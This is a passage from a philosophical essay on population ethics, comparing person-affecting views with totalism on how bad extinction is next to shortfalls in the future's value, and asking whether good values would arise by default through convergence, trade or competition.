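The choice between person-affecting views matters most when the people in one outcome are different from the people in the other. In Parfit's standard example, which Beckstead quotes, there is enough money for only one of two medical programmes. The first would test pregnant women for a condition that will disable the child they are carrying, and treat those who have it. The second would test women who are about to try for a baby for a condition that would cause the same disability. This condition has no treatment but always disappears within two months, so women who have it need only wait before conceiving. Either programme would mean 1,000 fewer disabled children.

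If the government cancels the first programme, 1,000 children will have a disability that they could have escaped. If it cancels the second, 1,000 children will also have the disability, but none of them could have escaped it, because different children would have been born if their mothers had waited two months. As long as their lives are worth living, cancelling the second programme makes none of them worse off. Yet the two programmes seem about equally worthwhile, and this conflict is known as the non-identity problem.

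Narrow person-affecting views compare outcomes only for people who exist in both, so on these views the second programme helps none of the children. Wide views, in the sense used here, match each disabled child with the different child who would have been born instead, and count the difference in welfare as a loss. If one outcome has more people than the other, the surplus has no match and the view ignores them. (Beckstead uses "wide" differently, for views on which coming into existence can itself benefit a person. Such views give new people full weight and so agree with totalism about the size of the loss.)

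In the long run, almost everything becomes a non-identity case. A war or a new law changes who meets whom and when they conceive, and after some generations entirely different people exist than would have otherwise. Wilkinson, in *How to neglect the long term*, argues that the stakes are astronomical even if making more people has no moral importance, because vast numbers of people will probably live in the future whatever we do. This is a strong argument against someone who holds a wide view. Someone who holds a narrow view can answer that which people will live depends on what we do, so hardly any of them could be better or worse off because of it.

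That answer has an implausible implication in a case Beckstead describes, where a disease will harm either many people now or a larger number later. Our choice affects which later people exist, and everyone's life is worth living either way. If later people count for nothing, we should let the disease strike later, however many more it would harm. Beckstead finds it much less plausible to discount harm to future people than to prefer helping existing people over creating new ones, and this is a good reason to favour wide views over narrow ones.

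### Four futures

Some arithmetic shows how the views differ over shortfalls. Suppose the eight billion people alive now have 40 good years left on average, and a trillion people will live after them, with 80 good years each. Any change of course would replace the trillion with different people. Compare this future with four others.

1. Painless extinction: everyone dies tonight in their sleep, and nobody comes after them.
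2. Half as many: only 500 billion people live later, with 80 good years each.
3. Different people, worse off: a trillion different people live later, with 40 good years each.
4. Many miserable lives: the trillion good lives go ahead, along with another 100 billion lives so bad that each counts as minus 50 good years.

The table gives the loss in each case, in trillions of good years.

| Case | Totalism | Narrow, without the asymmetry | Narrow, with the asymmetry | Wide, with the asymmetry |
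|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painless extinction | 80.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Half as many | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Different people, worse off | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Many miserable lives | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

All three person-affecting views treat the second case as no loss. The shortfall in the common-sense utopia is mostly of this kind, because its people could hardly be happier and it falls short mainly in having fewer of them than it could. On any of these views, the objection to ranking that shortfall beside extinction succeeds completely.

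It fails for the fourth case. Only the person-affecting view without the asymmetry ignores the miserable lives, and that view also implies that nothing is wrong with conceiving a child who will feel only pain. A future with slavery on a vast scale, or with great numbers of suffering digital minds, is therefore a loss on any person-affecting view that many people would want to hold.

Narrow and wide views disagree about the third case, which includes much of the worry about value drift. An essay from the Global Priorities Project points out that the main problem in Bostrom's evolutionary scenario is a drop in the quality of life, not a lack of people. If uploads give up love and play for repetitive work but their lives remain worth living, that is a large loss on a wide view and none on a narrow one. In Bostrom's other scenario, the uploads gradually cease to be conscious. Once nobody is left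 to have a good or bad life, the society is like an extinct one, and on both kinds of view the only loss is to those who lived through the change.

Beckstead also discusses moderate views, on which new people count for something but less than existing people. These views give the objection little support. If a new person's welfare counts for a tenth as much, painless extinction loses 8.32 trillion good years and halving the population loses 4 trillion. Halving is then 48% as bad as extinction, compared with 50% on totalism. Even if new people count for only a hundredth as much, halving is still 36% as bad. Both losses consist mainly of the welfare of people who are never born, so giving new people less weight reduces both.

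Critical-set views are meant to preserve some of neutrality without considering who is worse off. The simplest version subtracts a fixed amount from every life. If the amount is 30 good years, a life of 80 adds 50, extinction is a loss of about 50 trillion and halving the population is a loss of 25 trillion, so the comparison again resembles the totalist one. A more ambitious version uses a range of amounts, and ranks one outcome above another only if it is better for every amount in the range. With a range from 0 to 90, halving the population is neither better nor worse than the original future, while the third and fourth cases are definitely worse. Painless extinction isn't definitely worse either, because if we subtract 90, each future life counts as minus 10, and avoiding a trillion of them outweighs the 0.32 trillion good years that existing people lose. So although the result about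 halving the population may appeal to someone who shares the intuition behind neutrality, the same view gives no basis for condemning the killing of everyone.

### What is left of extinction

The main reply to the objection is in the first row of the table. Moving from totalism to any of the person-affecting views cuts the loss from painless extinction by 99.6%, from 80.32 trillion good years to 0.32 trillion. The remaining loss is only what existing people lose by dying early.

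Other examples do not even involve early deaths. In Beckstead's case of mass sterilisation, terrorists release a virus that makes everyone infertile but does no other harm, and within 150 years nobody is left. Existing people who wanted children or wanted civilisation to continue have a complaint. In his case of voluntary extinction, everybody agrees to stop having children and is slightly better off as a result. Nobody has a complaint, so on a strict person-affecting view there is nothing to regret. Beckstead agrees with his supervisor, the philosopher Larry Temkin, that this would still be bad.

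Thomas makes the same contrast with larger numbers. In his Good Future, 10^20 people live flourishing lives, and in his Extinct Future there are no future people. The asymmetry permits us to choose either one. Totalism implies that replacing a one-in-a-billion chance of the Extinct Future with the same chance of the Good Future would be worth sacrificing ten times the total welfare of everyone now alive. Thomas allows that someone who accepts the asymmetry might have other reasons to prefer the Good Future, but he doesn't expect them to justify a sacrifice anywhere near that large.

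Extinction is still terrible on these views, because it would kill eight billion people. It is also still worse than having half as many future people, so the objection is right about that ranking. But extinction would matter less than Parfit and Bostrom thought. In Parfit's comparison of two nuclear wars, the war that kills everyone would be only about 1% worse than the war that kills 99%, and there would be little point in a separate category for extinction. Someone can't consistently put extinction at the top of a list by citing astronomical numbers of future lives and then reject shortfalls because possible people can't lose anything.

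Some people who accept person-affecting views conclude that improving the future should take priority over preventing extinction, which is the opposite of what the objection is meant to support. In 2025 the Effective Altruism Forum held a debate on whether to put more effort into preventing extinction or into improving the futures in which we survive. One participant in the *Discussion Thread* argued that preventing extinction mainly benefits the billions who would otherwise die, whereas the welfare of an astronomical number of beings could be at stake if we survive, so those beings should come first. Another participant, who also favoured improving the future, didn't mind humans or digital minds going extinct as such and wouldn't see extinction through falling birth rates as a great moral catastrophe. Someone replied that present people want their families and cultures to continue, which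 gives even a person-affecting view some reason to ensure that there are happy people in future, but conceded that such wishes can't make preventing extinction astronomically valuable.

The figures in the table support this for wide views. The loss in the third case is 40 trillion good years, 125 times the loss from painless extinction, so even a 1% chance of that case is a greater expected loss than certain extinction. On a narrow view with the asymmetry, only trajectory changes that prevent misery can outrank preventing extinction, and making a decent future splendid for people who don't yet exist has no value. Whether a person-affecting view supports work on "better futures" therefore depends on the view and on whether the work aims to reduce suffering or increase flourishing.

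If miserable lives count and happy ones don't, as the strict asymmetry holds, then the fourth case is worse than extinction, even though it has ten times as many good lives as bad ones. Beckstead thinks this shows that the strict asymmetry is mistaken. He gives a similar example in which a mother can choose between a child with a 99.99% chance of flourishing and a 0.01% chance of a life not worth living, and a child whose life is certain to be neutral. On the strict asymmetry, the first option has only a downside, so she should choose the second.

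The philosopher Simon Knutsson objects to testing the asymmetry with examples of extinction. He argues that a test should vary only the welfare of the added people, but extinction also changes other things readers may care about, such as whether there is any art or knowledge. This is a fair criticism of the extinction examples, but it has less force against the mother's choice, in which nothing else is at stake.

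Thomas tries to repair the asymmetry rather than abandon it. In a talk on his paper, he distinguishes "hard" and "soft" verdicts about creating happy people when doing so makes people already alive worse off. On the hard verdict, we ought not to do it. On the soft verdict, the good lives can justify that loss but don't make it obligatory to accept, so either choice is permissible. The soft version avoids the conclusion that we ought to prefer extinction to a mostly happy future, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to prefer the mostly happy future.

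The wide view's verdicts are also hard to put on a single scale. If we leave out the deaths of existing people, a future with a trillion lives of 80 good years is no better than an empty one, and neither is a future with a trillion lives of 40 good years. But the first is much better than the second. On a single scale, both would have to share the empty future's position, and then neither could be better than the other. The losses in the table are therefore comparisons with one reference future and can't be treated as positions on a common scale. Thomas deals with conflicts of this kind by adapting the "beatpath" method, which Markus Schulze devised to settle elections in which voters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The method identifies which options are permissible without assigning each future a value, so it would not supply the number needed for a risk tally.

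### Superintelligence and people alive today

A recent paper applies the person-affecting view to a real decision. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when people should launch AI far more capable than themselves, if all that matters is the interests of those already alive. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. A successful launch leads to medicine that keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. A failed launch kills everyone immediately. If x is the chance of failure, launching raises life expectancy whenever

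(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, whenever x is below about 97%. The limit is much lower if the medicine is less impressive. If a successful launch extended average remaining life from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%, or 67% if life afterwards were also twice as good.

Bostrom then considers delaying the launch while safety research reduces the risk. People would keep dying of old age and disease during the delay. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is 9.4 years. If it starts at 20%, the best delay is about eight months. But if safety research made no progress, launching immediately would be best in the model even at a 95% risk of killing everyone.

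Later versions of the model include a preference for earlier benefits and diminishing returns to a longer life, since few people would accept an even chance of death for an even chance of doubling their lifespan. Both tend to lengthen the delay when life after the launch is no better than life now, but if quality of life improves enough, the preference for earlier benefits becomes a reason to launch sooner. Bostrom advises moving quickly towards the capability, then being prepared to pause briefly before deploying it fully.

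Bostrom warns that the analysis doesn't by itself support any policy, and he leaves the interests of possible future generations for later work. In earlier research that did count them, he found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made existential catastrophe less likely. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, reads the new paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. The contrast between Bostrom's two analyses shows how much of the usual concern about extinction comes from counting people who don't exist yet.

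The prospect of very long lives also changes the four-case comparison. If existing people could expect another 1,400 years each, painless extinction would deprive them of 11.2 trillion good years instead of 0.32 trillion. That loss is greater than the misery in the fourth case, so someone who holds the narrow view with the asymmetry would now rank extinction as the worst case. On a wide view, the third case would still be worse than extinction, but less than 4 times as bad instead of 125 times.

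Long lives would also give existing people a personal stake in whether the future goes well. A dictatorship that began in 2100 and lasted a thousand years would make them worse off, and every view in the family counts that as a harm. They might have much less to lose from a future that was merely modest in scale, since even a person who lived for 1,400 years would have little use for another galaxy. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), a written discussion accompanying the forum debate, Gloor defended the common-sense utopia on the grounds that it secures continuity for existing people, many of whom don't have goals that need huge resources.

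### When people judge extinction uniquely bad

Psychologists have tested how far ordinary judgements follow the person-affecting view. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) first surveyed 183 Americans, 78% of whom said that human extinction would be bad. Asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, the participants averaged 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the neutral midpoint. Those who thought it did were somewhat more likely to find extinction bad, but the correlation was only 0.22, compared with 0.51 between how good people expected the future to be and how bad they thought extinction was.

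In the main experiments, participants ranked a version of Parfit's three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% dying and extinction. Choosing the second difference means judging extinction uniquely bad.

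Schubert and colleagues randomly assigned people to different versions. One replaced the human victims with zebras, and another made people sterile instead of killing them. A third added a reminder that humanity could have a long future unless everyone died. In the utopia version, humanity survived under either of the first two outcomes and eventually had a very long future, better than today in every conceivable way. The table gives the share of each group who judged extinction uniquely bad.

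| Sample | Standard version | Zebras | Sterilisation | Reminder of the long term | Utopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British public | 23% | 44% | 47% | 50% | 77% |
| American public | 19% | 35% | 29% | 39% | 67% |
| Oxford students | 37% | – | – | – | 77% |
| People devoted to reducing existential risk | 86% | – | – | – | 95% |

The British study had 1,251 participants and the American study had 855. The other two had 196 students and 71 people whose top cause was existential risk. In the British and American studies, every difference from the standard version was statistically significant, except for sterilisation in the American sample.

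Unprompted, most people answer questions about extinction as a person-affecting theorist would, and Schubert and colleagues think this is partly because they focus on the victims. But most participants judged extinction to be much worse when they were told that the people who would otherwise have lived would be happy. On a strict person-affecting view, the happiness of people who don't exist yet shouldn't make that much difference. This suggests that many people who sound person-affecting weren't thinking about future lives, and haven't rejected their value.

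The experiments provide less evidence about shortfalls. In the utopia version, everyone who survives eventually gets a splendid future, so no participant had to compare extinction with surviving into a disappointing future. Participants also read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, which may have mattered to them as much as the missing happiness.

In surveys of two American samples and one Chinese sample, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*) found that between 66% and 70% of people thought extinction within the next century would be bad, while 21% to 27% thought it neither good nor bad. The reasons participants most strongly endorsed were the loss of all human progress, the failure of a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. The loss of progress doesn't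 fit a strict person-affecting view, because progress isn't a person. Participants thought painless extinction less bad than painful extinction, but on average still bad.

### Valuing humanity without wanting more people

One could better defend the usual ranking by holding that missing happy lives are no loss, but that humanity is valuable for its own sake, as a great work of art might be. Extinction would then destroy something irreplaceable, while a smaller population would not. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, examines a proposal of this kind by the philosopher Johann Frick, who argues that we can cherish and protect a thing without wanting more of it. For example, we want the Great Sphinx of Giza to last, but we don't think more Sphinxes would make the world better.

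Finneron-Burns replies that humans, unlike sphinxes, die. Humanity is more like a forest, which lasts only if new trees keep replacing the old ones, so anyone who wants humanity to continue must want at least some future people. It is unclear how many, but a forest doesn't need to cover the planet, and on this view a hundred billion people on Earth might be plenty. In the four-case test, painless extinction would be a grave loss while halving the population might be no loss, which is the result that critics of joint ranking want.

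Futures in which people survive but lose what made humanity worth cherishing pose a problem. Finneron-Burns imagines a virus that removes everyone's ability to reason. The species continues without complex language, art or science, and she suspects many people would deny that humanity had survived. Parfit described people for whom the worst thing about extinction would be the loss of future achievements in science, art and justice. Finneron-Burns argues that these people shouldn't prefer the virus to extinction, because it destroys the same achievements. Frick himself wants humanity to survive "in a flourishing state", not just to persist in grim conditions.

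Valuing humanity for its own sake therefore excludes some shortfalls from the comparison with extinction and keeps others. The common-sense utopia counts as little or no shortfall, because it contains everything Frick values. The society of unconscious uploads still counts as one, because it has lost the capacities he thinks make humanity special, and a world that had lost art and play might count too. But anyone who defends the special badness of extinction in this way has accepted that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone. They can no longer dismiss a shortfall because it has no victims, and they have to explain why a small, contented civilisation already secures so much of humanity's value.

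## Whether good values would come about by default

Someone can accept that unrealised flourishing is a real loss and still doubt that much flourishing will go unrealised. Many societies have abolished slavery and given women the vote, and later generations will probably be richer and better informed. If civilisation will do well as long as it survives, then F, the flourishing term in the Surviving and Flourishing model, is high, and extinction alone should rank as the top risk.

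Two claims would support this. Convergence is the claim that future people will find out what is worth having and pursue it. Easy eutopia, as MacAskill calls it, is the claim that a free and prosperous civilisation would reach a near-best future without aiming at one. A eutopia has at least 90% of the value of a best feasible future, and a "mostly-great" future has at least half. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Fin Moorhouse, compares the problem to an expedition to an uninhabited island, where the ship might arrive because the crew navigate well or because the island is large and close.

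Mild optimism about either claim isn't enough to make the shortfall the smaller problem. Suppose the chance of survival is 80%, as in MacAskill's main example, and a surviving civilisation either reaches a best feasible future or gets stuck at a tenth of its value. If it has a 70% chance of reaching the best future, F is 73%, and the shortfall is still about 1.5 times as large a problem as the risk to survival. The two problems are equally large only when the chance of reaching the best future is about 78%.

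### The optimal track

The convergence claim appears briefly in an exchange between Bostrom and Beckstead. In *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, Beckstead (2013) accepted Bostrom's view that the long-term future matters enormously, but denied that preventing existential catastrophe is therefore the best way to improve it, since lasting changes in social norms or political systems might do as much good. Bostrom replied by email that, on one view, any civilisation that is good enough will eventually approach "the optimal track". If so, small improvements made now hardly matter, because every such civilisation reaches about the same excellent outcome.

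*Beyond Existential Risk* compares this idea to gravity. Just as an object close enough to a planet falls towards it, a civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value might go on to achieve 90%. But a strong pull towards one outcome isn't enough, because that outcome could be poor. For example, cultural evolution might push every civilisation into the same mediocre form.

Beckstead agreed that convergence was a key question, but thought the argument for concentrating on existential risk would need high confidence in convergence. Bostrom didn't express such confidence in his reply. He gave no mechanism for convergence, and he allowed that global values and coordination might vary more or less continuously in some scenarios, with corresponding effects on the long-term outcome.

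According to Forethought, convergence must be widespread, accurate and motivational, meaning that most people with power arrive at the right view of what makes the future good and act on it. They must also be motivated to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be, because only this motivation leads them to look for their own mistakes. Philosophers call it wanting the good *de dicto*. If Alice instead wants the good *de re*, she may want to help the poor and believe that this is best, but she would carry on unchanged if she learned that something else was better.

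### Moral progress and present agreement

History is the most familiar reason for optimism. Attitudes to slavery, women and civil rights have improved over the past few centuries. The World Values Survey finds that societies tend to become more secular and more concerned with self-expression as they industrialise and then move to a knowledge economy. Most undemocratic governments now present themselves as democratic. If education and wisdom drove these changes, more of both should bring further progress.

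However, modern people judge the past by modern values, so history would look like progress to them whatever direction it had taken. MacAskill compares this to an image from Douglas Hofstadter, in which each person on a beach at sunset sees the line of reflected light pointing straight at them. Past changes in values may also have depended on who won which wars, or on what suited industrial economies, in which case they may not continue once human labour has lost its economic value. Some agreement also comes from pressure. In 1890, under intense pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, which most Mormons now disapprove of.

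Victims drove much of past moral progress. Oppressed groups could protest, strike and persuade others, but the roughly 200 million chickens that people slaughter every day cannot. Forethought points out that people could also design digital minds never to complain about their servitude, and that people who never exist can't object to being left out. So even if past moral progress was real, it may give little reason to expect progress on these questions.

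People with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. But these things are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement may end once everyone has plenty of them. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfying desires matters can both support building a hospital today. If a civilisation able to redesign minds created beings in constant bliss with hardly any desires, the two would disagree about whether it had done something wonderful.

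More reflection might widen such disagreements. Two people who set off from the same spot are still close together after ten metres, but may be far apart after a hundred miles. MacAskill suggests modelling moral reflection as a random walk in two dimensions, in which the expected distance between two views grows with the square root of time. Reflecting 10,000 times as long would then put them 100 times as far apart. This assumes that nothing pulls the views towards the same place, which someone who expects convergence would deny. The model gives a reason not to treat today's agreement as evidence of such a pull, but it isn't evidence that there is none.

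### Better advice

AI could lead people toward good values by improving how they reason. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom speculated that human brains may be unsuited to philosophy, and compared our most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs. Much moral disagreement also comes from factual mistakes or errors in logic, as when two people disagree about legalising euthanasia because they expect different consequences. Advanced AI could correct many of these errors. Forethought imagines each person running billions of simulations of what they would believe after millions of years of thought.

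People may not want to know what they would value after long reflection. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out, not whether it is wrong. Someone buying a birthday present for their partner might suspect that, after endless reflection, they would no longer think their partner deserved special treatment, but they would probably buy the present anyway. Even a sound argument may fail to persuade people if it takes a million years of thought to appreciate, much as a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE would have struggled to see why online privacy matters.

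The advice itself might also be bad. Effective Altruism Forum users discussed the essays in April 2026, after Tremlett (2026) invited questions and criticism in *Better Futures Highlight Week*. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, one participant worried that moral knowledge might depend on a moral sense that AI systems lack. Moorhouse saw no strong reason why AI systems couldn't reason morally as people do, but took seriously the possibility that AI systems would tell people what they want to hear. Developers can train a skill more easily when they have many uncontroversial correct answers, but people often disagree about what good moral reasoning looks like.

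A more promising possibility is that people who want to do whatever is in fact right could pool their evidence. They share a goal even when they disagree about what it requires, so each can learn from the others' judgements. The simplest model of this comes from the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question and each independently has a 60% chance of being right, the majority has about a 98% chance of being right.

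But if each of 101 voters has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right about 2% of the time. People who grew up in the same culture or consult the same AI model will also tend to make the same mistakes, so their 101 opinions may be little more reliable than one. Pooling opinions also appeals only to people who want the good *de dicto*. Someone devoted to a particular god, or to their own family, has no reason to treat a stranger's different devotion as evidence that they should change.

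### If there are moral facts

Convergence seems more likely if moral realism is true, meaning that there are facts about value that don't depend on what anyone thinks. Careful inquirers might then discover the same moral truths, as they discover the same mathematical ones. Forethought agrees that realism makes accurate beliefs more likely, but argues that it makes the right motivation less likely. If the truth about value doesn't depend on human wishes, it may strike most people as strange or even alien. Some philosophers think that moral beliefs necessarily motivate the people who hold them, and in that case people may avoid learning truths that would make demands on them. Others think someone can hold a moral belief without being moved by it. Then everyone could learn the truth and not act on it, just as many people already believe they should give to charity but don't.

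If there are no moral facts, "accurate" convergence has to mean something like agreement on what you yourself would want after ideal reflection. This narrows the gap between morality and motivation, but makes it harder to see why different people would reach the same values. Two people who both become classical utilitarians, and so want as much happiness as possible, still have to agree on which experiences are happiest, including ones nobody has ever had, and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. They may also disagree about how to reflect, for example about how far to trust an intuition that conflicts with a simple theory. Shared human nature is unlikely to settle all of these questions.

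One reply is that, after reflection, people might simply want others to get what they want. MacAskill compares expecting this to a six-year-old's confidence that a classmate will be their best friend forever. That seems a little too dismissive, since people who value tolerance have some reason to expect to keep valuing it. But tolerance helps only if other people's projects leave room for one's own, which depends more on compromise than on convergence.

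Forethought concludes that it has become less plausible that humans would converge on the same values while AI systems and aliens would not. Anything strong enough to bring billions of different people to the same precise view is probably a feature of the world, such as the force of the arguments or the nature of good experiences, and other intelligent beings could respond to it too. This is a problem for anyone who relies on convergence to rank extinction as the top risk, because human extinction would lose much less value if successors and aliens also came to hold good values. With the even odds used earlier for each kind of replacement, the expected loss would fall by about 75%.

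### The dictator who won't listen

*Beyond Existential Risk* tests whether values would converge on good ones by imagining an immortal dictator who holds all the power in the world. No rival can force the dictator to change, and everyone else's moral growth has no effect. The future goes well only if the dictator discovers what is valuable and chooses to promote it. The dictator might learn what is valuable and not care. Or, if moral beliefs are strongly motivating, the dictator might choose never to learn it, to avoid wanting something different.

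A surprising number of people who read drafts of Forethought's essay thought that even a global dictatorship would have a good chance of producing a mostly-great future. They could point out that a ruler in power for a million years might become curious about ethics, and would need to listen to AI advisers on the subject only once. But a ruler who saw this as a risk could order the advisers never to raise the subject, and use the lock-in methods described earlier to make the order last.

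The dictator case rules out the strongest form of the claim, that survival, intelligence and enough time guarantee a good outcome, because the dictator has all three and the outcome still isn't good. But the case is extreme, and it doesn't show that convergence is unlikely where many people share power.

### Abundance

A little moral concern may be enough to produce good outcomes if people are rich enough. Most people care mainly about themselves and those close to them, but each additional purchase for themselves benefits them less. A second house matters less to its owner than the first, and a tenth hardly matters at all. Saving a thousand lives, however, is worth about a thousand times as much as saving one. As people grow richer, they will therefore probably spend a larger share of their money on moral ends.

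Economists represent such preferences with a quasilinear utility function, which rises ever more slowly with one kind of spending and at a constant rate with another. Suppose a person's utility is

ln(x) + 0.001y,

where x is spending on herself and y is spending on moral ends. An extra unit adds 1/x to her utility if she spends it on herself and 0.001 if she spends it on moral ends. She therefore spends on herself until 1/x falls to 0.001, which happens at x = 1,000, and gives away everything beyond that. With 1,000 units she gives nothing, with 2,000 she gives half, and with 1,000,000 she gives 99.9%. If she cared only a tenth as much about moral ends, she would keep 10,000 units and still give away 99% of the million. Since AI could make the people who decide how to use cosmic resources millions or billions of times richer than anyone today, even faint moral concern might direct almost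 everything.

The mathematics is right, but it shows only that resources go to whichever desire levels off most slowly, and that desire needn't be moral. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that some people may want to live as long as possible, or to collect galaxies as others collect stamps. Suppose the person in the example also gains 0.0011 from each unit she spends on her collection, slightly more than she gains from moral spending. She would then keep about 909 units for ordinary comforts, put the other 999,091 into the collection, and spend nothing on moral aims.

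Rivalrous desires cause a similar problem. If only one person wants to be the richest in the world, she stops needing more wealth once she succeeds. But if many people want this, each needs more than the others, so their combined demand for wealth has no limit.

Even people who sincerely spend money on moral goals may choose the wrong ones. Someone who has satisfied all her selfish desires might build endless temples to her god. If that is a mistake, her generosity makes the future no better, yet the utility function is the same for her as for someone who spends the money well.

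Giving by today's billionaires offers some evidence, though it is hard to interpret. Forethought estimates that they hold about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that income. MacAskill thinks they might give 20–50% of what they spend rather than reinvest. Some may also plan to give more later. The 6% figure suggests that wealth alone doesn't make people generous, but 20–50% would fit the abundance argument fairly well.

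### Trade between value systems

Even if most people never converge on the right values, the minority who do might still get much of what they want through trade. A collector who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait can acquire most of them without owning much of the world's wealth, because he cares about them far more than their owners do. People can also trade for moral reasons. If Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, Bob can agree to recycle if Annie agrees not to litter, and both will think the world is better.

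The gains from trade between groups with different values could be enormous. Suppose most people want the common-sense utopia, while a minority wants as many happy lives as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and leave the minority the other 20 billion or so galaxies within reach, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. Sometimes two groups can use the same resources, as when those who value bliss and those who value wisdom create people who are both blissful and wise. Forethought considers this kind of trade the most likely route to a mostly-great future, and expects AI to help by finding bargains and making contracts reliable.

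Trade works much less well when both sides want as much as possible of the same thing. Two groups that worship different gods may have less to offer each other than to offer an environmentalist, since no temple can belong wholly to both. Abundance could make this situation more common. In the quasilinear example, a person's selfish wants take little to satisfy when she is poor, but once she is rich, every extra unit goes to a desire that never levels off. A bargain made before people become immensely rich might therefore leave much more for moral ends than one made afterwards.

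Without gains from trade, people with the right values could promote them only with the resources they already owned. Forethought roughly guesses that if one person in N has altruistic preferences, altruists will make up about ten in N of the people whose desires never level off. Suppose that one person in 1,000 is altruistic, that all altruists have the right values, and that everyone whose desires never level off holds equal resources. People with the right values would then control 1% of that group's resources. If value is also proportional to resources, the future would be worth about 1% of the best feasible one.

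Threats could make bargaining harmful. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to torture great numbers of them unless he hands over his resources. Bob ends up worse off whether he gives in or refuses. If harms count 100 times as much as equal amounts of good, using just 1% of resources to carry out threats would cancel out everything good that people did with the other 99%. Forethought hasn't studied the issue in depth and isn't sure that every group would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats.

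Trade also requires that some people with power hold the right values, and a small ruling group might not include any. Even where power is widely shared, a majority could ban things that a minority values highly. Good institutions could reduce both problems, but then a good future would depend on people building them, so it wouldn't come about by default.

The arguments about convergence and trade made MacAskill more optimistic. In *What We Owe the Future* he put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it might be. He later raised this to nearly 10%, and after further analysis settled on 5–10%. The 10% in his main example therefore already allows for the possibility that people will converge on what is good or reach it through trade. An objector who argues for a higher figure has to show that this allowance is too small.

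### What competition rewards

Even if most people mean well, the future could go badly if nobody can control how it turns out. Competition rewards whatever helps a group survive and spread, which may have little to do with what makes life worth living. In an example from Bostrom, more productive rivals outcompete uploaded minds that spend time on art and play.

An optimist might reply that people with good values can copy any winning strategy. Whether someone wants to fill a galaxy with happy people or with paperclips, they first have to gather resources and defend them, and their values only affect what they do with the resources at the end. The claim that good values therefore put people at no particular competitive disadvantage is known as the strategy-stealing assumption.

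The assumption fails when the winning strategy destroys what a group is competing for. For example, a group that wants only to expand could burn everything in each galaxy it reaches to get to the next one slightly sooner. A group that wants to live in those galaxies can't copy this strategy without destroying them. Honesty, care for vulnerable people and time spent reflecting could also put a group at a disadvantage if its rivals did without them.

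*Beyond Existential Risk* answers that future people will probably understand evolutionary forces well enough to coordinate against them. This answer is persuasive where competition leaves everyone worse off. In an arms race, all sides would rather spend less on weapons, and better ways to verify a treaty could let them do so.

Coordinating with the expansionists is much harder, because they would gain nothing they want from a treaty against burning galaxies. Everyone else would have to stop such groups from forming or keep them small, which might require something like Bostrom's singleton, with its risk of dictatorship. Expansionists are less of a danger if star systems are as easy to defend as MacAskill suspects, because latecomers with ruthless values could then take only unclaimed systems.

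Competition might sometimes favour altruists. People who care about the distant future have more reason to save, so their share of the world's wealth could grow. If a group started with 1% of all wealth, and its wealth grew 1% a year relative to everyone else's, it would own half of everything after about 460 years. But Forethought notes that patient people can be selfish or badly mistaken, and that the most important decisions may come too soon for slow growth to matter.

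A civilisation shaped entirely by competition might not be worthless. It would need great intelligence to build spacecraft and outwit its rivals, and consciousness may come with any mind that can model itself and the world, though nobody knows whether it does. If it does, such a civilisation might contain a great deal of experience, but nobody would have a competitive reason to make that experience pleasant.

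### An easy target

These difficulties would matter little if nearly every prosperous future were close to the best. People wouldn't have to agree on anything precise, and selection would have to go very badly wrong to do much damage. Adam Smith's butcher and baker feed the city out of self-interest, without planning to, and a good future might come about in a similar way.

The common-sense utopia, a future with a hundred billion wonderfully happy people, makes it attractive to think that value has an upper limit. *Beyond Existential Risk* grants that, intuitively, no future is so good that a 0.1% chance of it, with painless extinction otherwise, would be better than a guarantee of this utopia. On totalism, a gamble on a civilisation that fills billions of galaxies would be far better than the guarantee. Someone who rejects that gamble may therefore accept an upper limit on value.

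A simple version of this idea sets the value of a future at f(W), where W is total wellbeing and f is a function that rises towards a ceiling. One such function is the hyperbolic tangent, or tanh, which is 0 at zero and approaches 1 as W increases. If the common-sense utopia has W = 1, its value is tanh(1), or about 0.76. A future with ten times as much wellbeing has a value of almost exactly 1, so one with a billion times as much is hardly any better. The common-sense utopia therefore falls short of the maximum possible value by only about a quarter.

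The universe may contain vast numbers of alien civilisations, and if W includes their wellbeing, humanity can change the total only slightly. The curve is almost straight over such a small range, so settling twice as many galaxies would again be about twice as good, which is the demanding result that the ceiling was meant to avoid. To keep the target easy, the ceiling has to apply to the difference that humanity makes. MacAskill objects that such a view can rank one option above another even when the other gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value.

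Suffering is a bigger problem. Suppose we apply the function to goods and bads separately and subtract the second result from the first. Now imagine a civilisation spread over all 10^22 stars within reach, where every star system is as happy as the common-sense utopia except one, which is as miserable as the others are happy. The goods are worth almost exactly 1 and the bads subtract 0.76, so one star system in 10^22 reduces the value of the future to 0.24.

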